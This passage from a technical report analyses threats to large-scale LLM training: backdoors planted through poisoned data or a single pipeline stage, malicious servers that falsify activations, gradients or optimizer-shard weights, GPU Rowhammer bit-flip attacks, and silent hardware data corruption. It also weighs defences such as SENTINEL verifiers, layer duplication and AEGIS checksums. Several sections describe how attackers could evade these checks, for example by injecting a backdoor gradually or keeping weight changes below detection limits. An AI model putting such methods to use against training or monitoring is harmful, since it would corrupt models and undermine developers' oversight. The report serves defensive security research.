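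Other studies found backdoors that lasted. Souly and colleagues report that, of the backdoors Zhang and colleagues planted during pretraining, those that made the model produce gibberish survived post-training, but those that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a version of Anthropic's Claude to have backdoors that survived standard safety training, especially in larger models. Lin and colleagues suggest that their backdoor was easier to remove because it had little in common with the clean data. Their test was also stricter because it required an exact key. The evidence is therefore more worrying for large models than for small ones, but Hubinger and colleagues did not plant their backdoors during pretraining.

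CamoMark's watermark often became undetectable in Pythia after more fine-tuning, but it survived all the fine-tuning tests in Qwen. When Huang and colleagues tested for both participants' watermarks together, doubling the share to 6.6%, the signal survived every removal method they tried, including fine-tuning, deleting small weights, and training the model on new answers it had generated.

An attacker who still has a machine during post-training could avoid the problem by planting the backdoor then. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that about 50 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo took 50 to 90 examples, even when the dataset grew to 100,000. If 128 replicas shared 100,000 examples, each would process about 780, well above the number needed. With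 4,096 replicas, each would process only about 24, so the attacker would have to go through the data several times or send stronger gradients than an honest worker would.

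## Attacks from a pipeline stage, tensor slice or optimizer shard

An attacker who controlled one server in the middle of Llama 3's pipeline could send false activations and gradients to the other fifteen servers in the replica. The server also held the final weights for a small part of the model, and averaging would not protect those weights from tampering. The attacker could not train on poisoned documents, because the server handled neither the text nor the target tokens.

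### Nothing to compare inside a replica

Robust aggregation works because all the replicas estimate the same gradient, so a bad gradient can be compared with 127 others. The output of a stage inside a replica can't be checked this way. Stage 6 turns the output of stage 5 into the input of stage 7, and no other server does that calculation on the same text. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this a "lack of comparable values". In their example, a malicious stage sends a vector of zeros, and the next stage cannot check whether it is genuine.

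Tensor parallelism has the same problem. The eight GPUs in a server are supposed to produce different partial results, so a false one does not stand out, but it changes the total that all eight use next. One bad GPU can therefore corrupt the replica's calculations as much as a bad server can. This matters if only one chip is faulty, but it makes no difference to an attacker who already controls the whole server.

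The closest comparison is with the same stage in the other 127 replicas, which have the same weights but process different text. Their outputs should therefore be statistically similar but never match. Lu and colleagues point out that activations also vary more with the text than gradients do, so averages are a poor guide to what any one activation should be.

A robust rule can still reject the replica's finished gradient. But it cannot identify which of the sixteen servers corrupted it, because false values from one server affect the gradients the others compute.

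### How a false activation spreads

Suppose the attacker controls stage 6 of 16 and changes the activations it sends forward. Stages 7 to 16 then work with wrong inputs, and the last stage computes the wrong loss. The backward pass carries these errors to every stage, so even stages 1 to 5, which did their forward calculations correctly, compute wrong gradients for their weights. If the attacker instead falsifies only the gradient it sends back, the error reaches stages 1 to 5 but not stages 7 to 16.

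*SENTINEL* gives a bound on the effect. If one replica's activations at stage s contain a small error δ, the averaged gradient for that stage's weights changes by at most

(G/d) · ‖δ‖, where G = L_θ · L_(s+1) · L_(s+2) · … · L_p.

Here d is the number of replicas and p the number of stages. L_θ limits how strongly the stage's output depends on its weights, and each of the other factors limits how much a later stage can magnify an error. Averaging divides the error by d, but the later stages may multiply it. Ten later stages that each magnify the error by a factor of 1.1 magnify it by 2.6 in total, while a factor of 1.5 per stage gives 58. With 128 replicas, and leaving L_θ aside, the resulting error is 2% of the original in the first case and 45% in the second. These are worst cases, and a real model may magnify errors much less.

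The paper also measured the damage to a 600-million-parameter Llama-style model trained by 128 workers in eight replicas of 16 stages. In most tests, two of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious, and a quarter of the attackers were active at a time. Without a defence, replacing activations with zeros raised the final loss from 3.82 to 11.76. Zeroing the gradients passed between stages raised it only to 3.94, but some gradient attacks were much worse, and random values raised it to 9.60. One server among Llama 3's 2,048 would have far less influence than these attackers.

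### Flipped activations and duplicated layers

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with up to 7 billion parameters on a single pipeline of six machines. In one attack, a malicious stage flipped the sign of the activations it sent forward. In another, it sent back random noise instead of gradients.

When the attacker flipped signs in 70% of training iterations, GPT-2's perplexity on web text rose from 53 to 3,226. The smallest rise in the six tests at that rate was from 30 to 52, for a smaller model on Wikipedia text. At 30%, the results were erratic. GPT-2's perplexity on web text still reached 989, but in four of the six tests, the attacked model did better than the one trained without an attack. Lu and colleagues suspect that the unattacked models had overfitted, or learned the training text too closely. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of occasional attacks.

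The damage was probably worse because there were no other replicas. In the *SENTINEL* tests, which had eight replicas, flipping the activations' signs raised the loss only from 3.82 to 4.11. Engineers who knew what loss to expect would easily notice even that increase.

To detect this kind of tampering, Lu and colleagues propose duplicating layers.

1. Each stage keeps a copy of the previous stage's layers as well as its own.
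2. It receives the previous stage's input and output, runs the input through the copy, and checks that the outputs match.
3. It also receives the output of the stage two places back. This shows whether the previous stage reported its real input.

When a mismatch occurs, the malicious stage could be the one that raised the alarm or either of the two before it. The alarm may be false, or the stage two places back may have sent different values to different receivers. If all messages go through a trusted central server, only the stage that raised the alarm and the one before it remain suspect. The system can then skip both for that iteration instead of restarting the iteration.

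The paper's claim of 100% detection is based on a logical argument, not a measured rate. The argument assumes that the first and last stages are honest and that a copied layer always gives the same result as the original. In an earlier version of the work, Lu and colleagues kept the copies consistent by turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training. With sign flipping in half of all iterations, GPT-2's perplexity on web text was 37 with the full system and 2,435 without it.

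The drawback is that every stage's work has to be done twice. *SENTINEL* estimates that this halves the training speed. A Llama 3 server would also have to hold about sixteen layers instead of eight, and memory was already tight.

### A backdoor from one stage

Ersoy and colleagues planted a backdoor by controlling a single pipeline stage. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on conversations about finance. They split its 16 layers into four stages of four layers. The attacker controlled only the second stage and could not read the prompts or the answers.

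The attacker prepared the backdoor before the real fine-tuning run began. Starting from the same public model, it trained only the second stage, teaching the model to answer dangerous requests when the prompt contained a trigger word and to respond safely otherwise. It then added the resulting change in weights to that stage in small portions over roughly the first third of the real run.

A separate safety model then classified the answers to dangerous requests that had not appeared in training. It rated 80% of the answers safe after fine-tuning without an attack, but only 6% after the attack when the prompt contained the trigger. The loss on ordinary finance conversations hardly changed, so a developer watching it would have had little reason to investigate.

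The team also gave the finished model safety training, using safe answers to dangerous requests. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the prompts. The same training erased the backdoor in a comparison run where the attacker had added the whole change at the start of fine-tuning.

Ersoy and colleagues conclude that gradual injection makes a backdoor more robust. This may be right, but the two attacks also differed in timing. The one-time change went through all 750 steps of fine-tuning before safety training, while the last portion of the gradual change went through only about 500. Safety training also used only one-tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate, so stronger safety training might have removed more of the backdoor.

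According to the abstract, the attack works whatever data the model is learning from, but the experiments use one small model and one fine-tuning dataset. The attacker also needed the starting weights and the exact division of the model into stages. An attacker that did not know the division could prepare a separate change for each possible stage, with extra work. Doing without the starting weights would be harder, and a company fine-tuning its own unreleased model would keep them secret.

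The attacker also held the only copy of its stage, which is an even bigger difference from a frontier run. Any change it made to the weights became part of the model. Llama 3's main layout had 128 copies of each stage, and every server received new weights after each step. If one server altered its copy, the change would distort its replica's gradient for that step, and the next update would overwrite the altered weights. To make the change last, the attacker would have to push it through the averaged gradient, where its replica has a 0.8% share, or make it in the weights that its server sends to the others.

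### The owner of a shard

Each GPU in the Llama 3 training run updated its own shard of the master weights, the high-precision copy that the optimizer works on. Each shard held about 25 million parameters, and a server with eight GPUs controlled about 198 million. If the software divided each layer evenly among the replicas, one server updated 1/128 of the weights in each of its eight or so layers.

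The attacker can change these weights without a false gradient by having its server discard the gradient sum it receives and send out different weights. Clipping does not prevent this because it happens before the optimizer updates the weights.

| What a middle server falsifies | Weights affected | What dilutes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Activations sent forward | Up to all 405 billion | Averaging over 128 replicas |
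| Gradients sent back | Those of earlier stages | Averaging over 128 replicas |
| Gradients for its own layers | About 25 billion | Averaging over 128 replicas |
| Updated weights for its own shards | About 198 million | Nothing |

The replicas could compare hashes of their weights after each step. The comparison would catch an attacker who sent different values to different replicas, but not one who sent the same false values to all. Restarting from a checkpoint would help only if it was saved before the attack, because later checkpoints would contain the altered weights.

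Receivers could also check how far each weight has moved. With typical settings, AdamW changes a weight in one step by little more than the learning rate, so a much larger jump would reveal an error. But an attacker could stay below this limit and push in the same direction at every step. At Llama 3's highest learning rate, 0.00008, a weight could move by 0.01 in 125 steps, or about 12 minutes. Many weights in a model this wide are probably no larger than 0.01.

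A GPU in another server could provide a more reliable check by repeating the sum and the optimizer's calculation. The extra master weights and running averages would take only about 0.3 GB on each GPU, at 12 bytes per parameter. The second GPU would also need the gradients for that shard, which could double the reduce-scatter traffic. At full network speed, this would add about 0.25 seconds to a six-second step if none of it overlapped with computation. Both GPUs would have to add the gradients in the same order to get identical results. The protocol by Gorbunov and colleagues already checks the sum, but a developer would still need to check the optimizer's calculation.

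It is unclear whether an attacker who controls one server's shards could plant a backdoor. The stage that Ersoy and colleagues altered had roughly 240 million weights, close to the 198 million that a Llama 3 server owns. But that stage consisted of complete layers and held about a fifth of the model's weights, while the server owns only pieces of layers, which add up to 0.05% of the model. The attacker would also need to know how the rest of the model responds to a change, and a server in a pipeline has the weights of only one stage. A machine in Nvidia's pipeline-free layout could learn more, because its GPUs fetch most of the weights outside the experts from their neighbours.

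Degrading the model would be easier, because the attacker could add errors to its shard without knowing the other weights. The errors would have to be small enough that the rise in loss looked like ordinary variation.

### Statistical checks between stages

*SENTINEL* describes a cheaper defence than duplicating every layer. Trusted computers called verifiers sit between the stages and examine every message. For each stage, they keep a running average of the activations from all replicas:

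m_t = β · m_(t−1) + (1 − β) · (average activation at step t).

The verifiers keep a similar average for the gradients passed back. They compare each worker's message with this average in four ways, including the size of the difference and the share of values with the opposite sign. If any of the four measures is unusually large compared with recent messages, they flag the worker. Five violations normally lead to a ban, although a worker can clear one by sending normal messages for 100 steps. An extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban.

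One false activation can make every later stage look suspicious, so the verifiers notify one another when they flag a worker. In the backward pass, they send the affected workers the running average of the gradients instead of the corrupted values.

The method assumes that:

- the first and last stages are honest, because they handle the text and compute the loss;
- fewer than half of the workers at each other stage are malicious;
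- only honest workers take part in a warm-up period, which lasted 1,000 steps in the main tests;
- the verifiers themselves are honest and see every message between stages.

The second assumption holds easily with one malicious server among 128 copies of a stage. A thousand honest steps would also be a tiny part of a frontier run, provided the attacker arrived after them. The first assumption is more restrictive because, in a 16-stage pipeline, it excludes one server in eight, including those that handle the training text or the right answers.

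Network traffic should not be an obstacle to the check. At 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, a Llama 3 replica sent about 4.3 GB of activations across each stage boundary per step, and about as much in gradients on the way back. Averaged over a six-second step, this is about 1.4 GB per second, while the eight network links of one server can carry 400 GB per second. But the servers sent these messages directly to each other, so a developer would have to add verifiers or run the check on the receiving servers, one of which could be malicious.

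The paper measures detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged workers that were malicious with the share of malicious workers that were caught. F1 scores were between 94% and 100% for most activation attacks on the 600-million-parameter model. When 37.5% of the workers at each stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, the scores were 87% to 90%, although the final loss stayed close to normal. The introduction's description of scores as consistently above 90% therefore doesn't hold for every test.

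The largest test used a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 workers. The score was 79.6%, and the verifiers caught only 68.6% of the attackers. The final loss was 3.71, versus 3.67 without an attack. In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the verifiers caught every worker that sent outdated activations, but about five of every eight workers they flagged were honest.

When the verifiers compared each message only with the current average, without the history in the running average, 77% of the workers they flagged were honest, and the final loss rose to 6.25.

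Even with that history, the verifiers missed every attacker that flipped some or all of the signs of the gradients passed back. This is probably because these gradients have no consistent sign from one text to the next, so flipping them leaves the statistics almost unchanged. The final loss in these tests was 3.89 to 3.99, compared with 3.82 normally. At the top of that range, perplexity is about 19% higher, although the paper describes the effect of undetected attacks as limited. An increase of that size would be a success for an attacker who wants to degrade the model quietly. A single attacker among 128 replicas would have a smaller effect.

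### Would the verifiers notice a gradual backdoor?

*SENTINEL* aims to prevent disruption of training and does not cover backdoors or cheating during the all-reduce. Its theorem bounds how far undetected errors can keep training from converging. As with robust aggregation, this does not rule out a backdoor.

The method could not have protected the run in which Ersoy and colleagues planted their backdoor. Each stage had only one worker, so there was no honest majority to compare the attacker with. The run also lasted 750 steps, less than the 1,000-step warm-up.

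With many replicas and a longer run, the verifiers could compare an altered stage with honest copies. But finance conversations would rarely, if ever, contain the trigger, and the altered model's loss on them was almost as low as the normal model's. Its activations might therefore stay within the usual variation between texts. This is a guess, because similar loss does not prove similar activations, and neither team measured how similar they were.

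In the closest test in *SENTINEL*, attackers who knew how the verifiers worked imitated the running average while gradually moving their messages towards a chosen target. The verifiers caught every attacker. Without the verifiers, this attack raised the loss to 7.78, so it was far more disruptive than the backdoor.

An attacker who altered the weights in its own shard would be even harder to detect this way. All 128 replicas would receive the same false weights, so no replica's activations would differ from the others'. If the change was large enough, the verifiers would flag more than half the workers at a stage, treat the change as a natural shift in training and clear them all.

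Comparing duplicated layers would reveal a stage that changed only its own weights, provided the next stage updated its copy independently. The comparison would miss false weights sent out by the owner of an optimizer shard, because all the copies would receive them. Another machine would have to repeat the optimizer's calculation to detect those.

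## Laboratory attacks on accelerator memory

In the attacks described so far, the attacker controls a whole server. Someone with only an ordinary user account on that server can't normally access the training program's data, but since 2025 researchers have altered other users' data in GPU memory by exploiting a physical weakness of the memory chips. They attacked finished models and the tables that control access to memory. None of the experiments attacked a training run, so the effect on training has to be inferred from how training uses memory.

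### Rowhammer and error correction

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells lie in rows. The chip has to open a whole row to read any cell in it. Rapidly opening the same row thousands of times makes charge leak from cells in nearby rows, until some of their bits flip. By repeatedly reading its own data, a program can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change data it has no permission to write.

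GPU memory refreshes every row at least 30 times a second to restore its charge, so an attacker has to flip a bit between two refreshes. Many chips also detect rows that are opened unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. Attackers have evaded this defence by opening more rows than the chip can track.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores check bits along with the data. On the Nvidia workstation cards in these experiments, one byte of check bits appears to protect each 16 bytes of data. If one bit in a block flips, the failed checks identify it and the hardware corrects it. If two flip, the hardware detects the error but reports it as uncorrectable. Three flips can fail the same checks as a single flip elsewhere in the block. The hardware then changes a fourth, correct bit and reports a successful correction.

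### From eight flips to control of the host

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000 with GDDR6 memory, which is common on workstation cards. With ECC off, the attack could flip eight bits across four banks (sections of a memory chip).

One bit flip was enough to ruin an image classifier that another user was running on the same card. The attacker steered the victim's 16-bit weights onto a vulnerable memory cell and tried up to 50 positions for each model. In one case, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 0.1% after a flip in the top bit of a weight's exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale. In this format, changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Flips in the mantissa, which holds the number's digits, changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

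Nvidia responded in July 2025 by urging customers to turn on ECC, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. The advice also covered the A100, H100 and B200, which developers use for large training runs. ITdaily's *Nvidia GPUs Vulnerable to Bitflip Attack; Enabling ECC Helps* lists all three under the heading "Vulnerable GPUs", but the GPUHammer team had tested an A100 and found no bit flips.

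Three attacks published in 2026 used bit flips to take over the machine. They targeted page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations and so determine which memory it can reach. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues flipped a bit in a page table entry so that the attacker could edit one of its own page tables. The attacker could then read and write all the memory on both the GPU and the host computer. The team tested 25 cards, and nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable.

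GeForge achieved the same by corrupting the page directory, according to Punto Informatico's *Scoperti tre nuovi attacchi Rowhammer contro GPU NVIDIA*. An IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can access, stops both attacks. However, the default BIOS settings leave it off, according to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GPUBreach, which also exploited bugs in Nvidia's driver, gained full control of the host even with the IOMMU on.

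ECC still protected against all three. EGI (2026), a European research computing infrastructure, advised its sites to enable ECC and to avoid sharing GPUs between users.

### The attack that defeated ECC

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) reported far higher flip rates on four workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, four banks of each card contained between 18,000 and 94,000 vulnerable bits. Some were too close together for ECC to have corrected them. In 387 cases, two flips fell in the same 16-byte block, and in two cases, three did.

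The team could test the attack with ECC enabled only on the A6000, because the other cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let customers enable it. The attack caused 94 uncorrectable errors on the A6000, about one per hour, and one silent corruption. Either kind of error could give an ordinary user full control of the host. An uncorrectable error stops every program on the card, but only after about 10 milliseconds, and until then a program can use the corrupted page table. Taking over the host this way requires the IOMMU to be off, whereas the silent corruption worked with it on. The paper shows host takeover with ECC enabled only for the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports it for all four cards.

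| Attack | Cards | Average flips per bank, ECC off | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 2 | Ruined an image classifier |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 129 | Control of GPU and host memory |
| GeForge | A6000 | 2.2 | Control of GPU and host memory |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 5.6 | Control of the host despite the IOMMU |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 4,548 to 23,597 | Control of the host despite ECC |

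The GPUThor paper supplies the figures for GeForge and GPUBreach. It gives 95 for GDDRHammer, lower than the 129 that Hu and colleagues report.

Nvidia's latest guidance no longer relies on ECC alone. According to OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for scientific research, Nvidia recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and using data-centre products where customers need more assurance. A sudden rise in corrected errors could reveal an attack in progress. But in the GPUThor tests, the counter for corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stopped rising.

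### High-bandwidth memory

Large training runs mostly use chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory in layers. The H100s that trained Llama 3 have it, as do the GB300s in Nvidia's pipeline-free tests. None of the five attacks flipped a bit in HBM. GPUHammer tried an A100, and GPUThor searched one gigabyte of memory on an A30. Neither paper reports testing an H100 or a Blackwell data-centre chip.

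This does not show that HBM is immune. The GPUHammer paper cites tests with special equipment in which bits in HBM2, an older generation, began to flip after about 20,000 openings of a row, compared with about 12,300 on the A6000. Many HBM chips also have built-in ECC, which can hide single flips from researchers. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature enable it automatically. HBM's Rowhammer defences may also differ from GDDR6's, so patterns that work on GDDR6 may fail on HBM while others would succeed. On the A6000, better patterns raised the number of flips about 7,000-fold in roughly a year.

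Lin and colleagues argue that their silent corruptions would still allow a takeover on server chips such as the A100, because those chips use ECC of similar strength. An attacker would have to flip three bits in one block of HBM, which the team has not done. They plan to present the GPUThor work at a conference in November 2026.

### What a flip would do to a training run

If ECC is on, most single bit flips would have no effect on training, and two flips in a block would be easy to notice. Nvidia says an uncorrectable error on an A100 or H100 affects only the application that encounters it. But a training run is one application spread over thousands of GPUs, so if one process crashes, the others usually have to wait or restart from a checkpoint. An attacker could waste a lot of computing time this way without changing the model.

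If a flip does get through, its effect depends on what it changes.

| What the flip changes | How long the wrong value stays in memory | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| An activation | Less than one step | One replica's gradient |
| A gradient, before the sum | Less than one step | One parameter's average gradient |
| A replica's working copy of a weight | Until the system overwrites it | That replica's gradients |
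| A master weight | Until training corrects it | Every replica and later checkpoints |

Averaging dilutes an ordinary error in an activation or gradient, but not an enormous one. The 32-bit format for gradients has more exponent bits than the 16-bit format used in the GPUHammer tests, so flipping the top one can multiply a number by about 3 × 10³⁸. That number would dominate the average even after clipping. The run would lose most of one batch's benefit, but AdamW would move the affected weight by only a few times the learning rate. An infinite or undefined value could spread through the sum to every replica unless the software skipped the step. Engineers would probably notice either event in the gradient norm.

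In Llama 3's training, the next update would overwrite a working copy of the weights that contained a flipped bit. In a system where each replica updates its own full copy of the weights, the error could last much longer. The replica would keep computing gradients for a slightly different model until the software replaced its weights with a correct copy.

Master weights are more sensitive, for the same reason that a malicious shard owner is dangerous. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit master weight of 0.01 would turn it into about 3 × 10³⁶ and wreck the model at once. Flipping any other bit would change the weight by at most 0.15. At Llama 3's highest learning rate, training could undo a change that large in about 1,900 steps, or three hours, if the gradients consistently pushed the weight back. But they might not, because a single weight among 405 billion may matter very little.

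The optimizer's running averages also persist from step to step. If a bit flip makes the average of squared gradients enormous, AdamW divides the parameter's updates by the square root of that average, and the parameter almost stops changing. With a common setting that keeps 99.9% of the average at each step, recovery could take nearly 90,000 steps, or about six days. One frozen parameter in a model this large would probably go unnoticed, but it would do very little damage.

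### Random damage and aimed backdoors

Random bit flips, including those from faulty hardware, may therefore crash a run, waste a batch or change the model too little to notice, but they are very unlikely to plant a backdoor.

Targeted bit flips can do more than random ones. The GPUThor paper cites work by Coalson and colleagues on jailbreaking language models (making them answer requests they should refuse) with at most 25 targeted flips. It also cites Li and colleagues, who argue that one flip is enough to plant a backdoor in a neural network. But an attack on a finished model is easier to plan than one on a model still in training, because an attacker who has the weights can work out in advance which bits to change, and later training won't alter those bits.

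The weights change at every training step, so a bit flip chosen for the current model may affect the final one differently. An attacker could wait until the last few steps, but would still have to predict the final weights well enough to choose the right bits. The attacker also can't choose which memory cells are vulnerable, so it has to get the right part of the model into a vulnerable cell, and the bit must flip in the right direction. With ECC on, the attack needs at least three suitable flips in one block, and the hardware then adds a change of its own. The A6000 tests found only one such case in four banks.

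By comparison, the attacker in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues could freely change every weight in its pipeline stage. Someone who controls a server can likewise change anything the server stores or sends, so they do not need Rowhammer.

### Who would need this attack

Rowhammer is useful to an attacker who can run programs on the hardware but has no special privileges, such as another customer on a shared cloud GPU or the author of a program that runs on the server under a restricted account. Small fine-tuning jobs might realistically run on shared GPUs, but developers normally dedicate whole servers to a frontier run.

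Where users share hardware, two Nvidia features block the GPUHammer attack on another user's model by keeping the attacker's data and the victim's in separate memory banks. Multi-Instance GPU divides a card's memory between users, and confidential computing assigns whole GPUs to a single virtual machine.

An attacker who wants to corrupt training would gain more from taking over the host than from flipping bits in the model. A restricted program that gained control of an ordinary server this way could alter any gradient that server sends, and the attestation report from boot would not reveal it. Control of the host would not be enough if the training software ran inside a confidential virtual machine. All the published takeovers used cards with GDDR6 memory, which frontier runs rarely use. Even for those cards, Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation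 GPUs* that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside a laboratory.

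## Field studies: faulty accelerators as unintended bad workers

Some faulty accelerators send wrong gradients without any attacker. The cause is silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result but raises no error. Developers have studied such chips in training runs with thousands of GPUs, far larger than any published attack experiment. Their findings give a rough idea of how much wrong arithmetic a run can tolerate before anyone notices.

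### How often chips go wrong

During 54 days of Llama 3's training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six of them to silent data corruption, or about one every nine days. In *Gemini* (2023), Google said it expected such corruption to affect training of its first Gemini models every week or two. For the models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's software automatically repeated any step with suspicious metrics. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these repeats revealed hardware corruption, which is about one in every 6,700 training steps. None of these figures includes corruption that went unnoticed.

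A chip that passes its tests on delivery can still fail later. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared about a year afterwards. The standard stress tests that the company's engineers had relied on missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Many of the faults occurred only with particular input data. When the team repeated the workload that had exposed a fault, some GPUs made the error every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million repeats. A clean test result, like an attestation report, describes the machine only at one moment.

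### Fifteen faulty servers

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. Some had been healthy at first and began to fail after doing training work. The team paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both. The compiler fixed the order of every operation, so all the healthy servers produced identical results, and any difference within a pair had to come from a fault.

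They first compared the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward blocks, the two main parts of each layer. After each block, they replaced the faulty server's output with the correct one so errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 servers made errors in this test, often in short bursts separated by long error-free periods. The wrong values were usually rare but could be far off. In the worst case, on one server, they differed from the correct values by more than 100 times on average.

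Next, the team let errors build up within a step, compared the finished gradients, and then reset the weights to the correct ones. This test used a model the size of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On the worst server, the difference between the faulty and correct gradients reached 5.1% of the correct gradient's length. On the median server, it reached 0.8%. In a run with 128 replicas, averaging would reduce the 5.1% error to about 0.04%, if all the replicas' gradients were equally long.

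Finally, Ma and colleagues pretrained the model for 2,500 steps without correcting any errors. The loss was nearly identical on all the servers, but the weights on the faulty servers gradually drifted away from the correct weights. One server made no errors until step 450, and then its weights drifted quickly too. The weights drifted at a similar speed on most servers, even though some servers made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues concluded that a fault merely pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then drives the paths apart. This drift does not mean the model is worse.

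Faults can also do serious damage during fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models from faulty servers did about as well as the one from the healthy server, and their answers differed from its answers no more than if the team had shuffled the training data differently. However, the loss spiked on several servers during training on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset. Most recovered, but on Node 6 a spike near the end of training left the model with an accuracy of zero.

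| Server | Wrong values in attention, forward pass | Largest gradient error in pretraining | CosmosQA accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | None | 90.8% |
| Node 6 | 2 in a billion | 0.4% | 0% |
| Node 10 | 1 in 200 | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| Node 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% | 90.6% |

Node 6's gradient errors in pretraining were among the smaller ones, while Node 11, which had the largest, produced a good model. The size of a server's errors in one run therefore does not reliably predict the harm it might do in another. Node 6 also produced normal models on other datasets, so the damage depended on the task and on when the errors occurred.

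These experiments may understate how often the servers make errors in normal use. Exchanging data after every block left the accelerators less busy, which seems to have suppressed some faults. One server rarely made errors in the block test but computed a wrong gradient at every step when the team compared only gradients. On the other hand, each faulty server did all the work of training its model, whereas a server in Llama 3's main layout did 1/2,048 of the work.

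### Which errors matter

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, created the errors themselves, so they could choose where each fault occurred, which Ma and colleagues could not. They trained Llama-style models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU and flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. They restored each bit immediately after the multiplication, so only that calculation was wrong.

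Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. The models used a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits. Flipping one of the lowest three, which changes a number by a factor of 2, 4 or 16, did not noticeably change the final loss. The next two bits change it by a factor of 256 or 65,536, and flipping either raised the loss. Flipping one of the top three produced undefined values.

Errors in the backward pass were much more harmful than errors in the forward pass. The gradient norm stayed at about 2 in most runs, but some backward-pass errors raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and a few made it infinite. When the norm is infinite, clipping shrinks the whole gradient to zero, so one faulty GPU could waste every replica's work on that batch. Altenbernd and colleagues did not test this with more than one GPU.

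The frequency of the errors also mattered. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model reached a loss of 4.30 both without errors and with errors in one step out of 1,000. The loss was 4.33 with errors in one step out of 100, 4.77 with errors in one out of ten, and 7.38 with errors in every step.

In longer, 10,000-step tests, the team injected a fault into the most sensitive operations about once every 100 steps and let it last up to five steps. The largest model's loss rose from 3.26 to 3.34. Across the three model sizes, the faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or about 30 to 40 steps per fault. Real faults are much rarer and more varied. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a simulation study of a GPU's circuits, found that single-bit flips were a minority of the errors.

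The forward pass may not be as safe as these results suggest. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 100,000 values at a time in two models with fewer than 140 million parameters. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, hardly changed the loss when they occurred but left the largest difference in loss at the end of training. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger jumps that soon faded. The team compared these differences with a normal variation in final loss of less than 0.0005, so even the lasting damage may have been small.

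### Checking the arithmetic during training

Since stress tests miss so many defective GPUs, a developer may want to check the training run's calculations. ByteDance had already located faulty machines by replaying work on different groups of them, but *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that this took a lot of computation. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system developed by ByteDance and Tsinghua University that needs less computation. AEGIS quickly checks results during training and later recalculates the ones that look suspicious.

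The first kind of check is a checksum for matrix multiplication. If C = AB, then the row sums of C must equal A multiplied by the row sums of B:

(AB)𝟏 = A(B𝟏),

where 𝟏 is a column of ones. For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Then C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them also gives 41 and 93. If a fault changed the 22 to 30, the first row of C would add up to 49 and the check would fail. The right-hand side is cheap to calculate because it replaces one of the matrices with a single column.

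Rounding makes this comparison difficult. Training mostly uses 16-bit numbers, so the two sides never match exactly, and the rounding errors can hide a real fault. Modern GPUs add up each product in 32 bits before rounding the result to 16, and AEGIS computes its checksum from the 32-bit values. In tests with artificial errors, a checksum computed after rounding could reliably detect only errors about 10,000 times as large as those AEGIS could detect.

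Precision may not have been the only problem with earlier checksums. Ma and colleagues tried one on their faulty servers in full 32-bit arithmetic, and it regularly flagged errors on only one server. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that those servers' faults were outside the matrix multiplication units.

AEGIS has a similar check for attention, which computes each token's output as a weighted average of vectors called values. If P is the matrix of weights, each of its rows adds up to 1. The backward pass computes the gradient for the values as dV = PᵀdO, where dO is the gradient for the output. It follows that

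𝟏ᵀdV = (P𝟏)ᵀdO = 𝟏ᵀdO,

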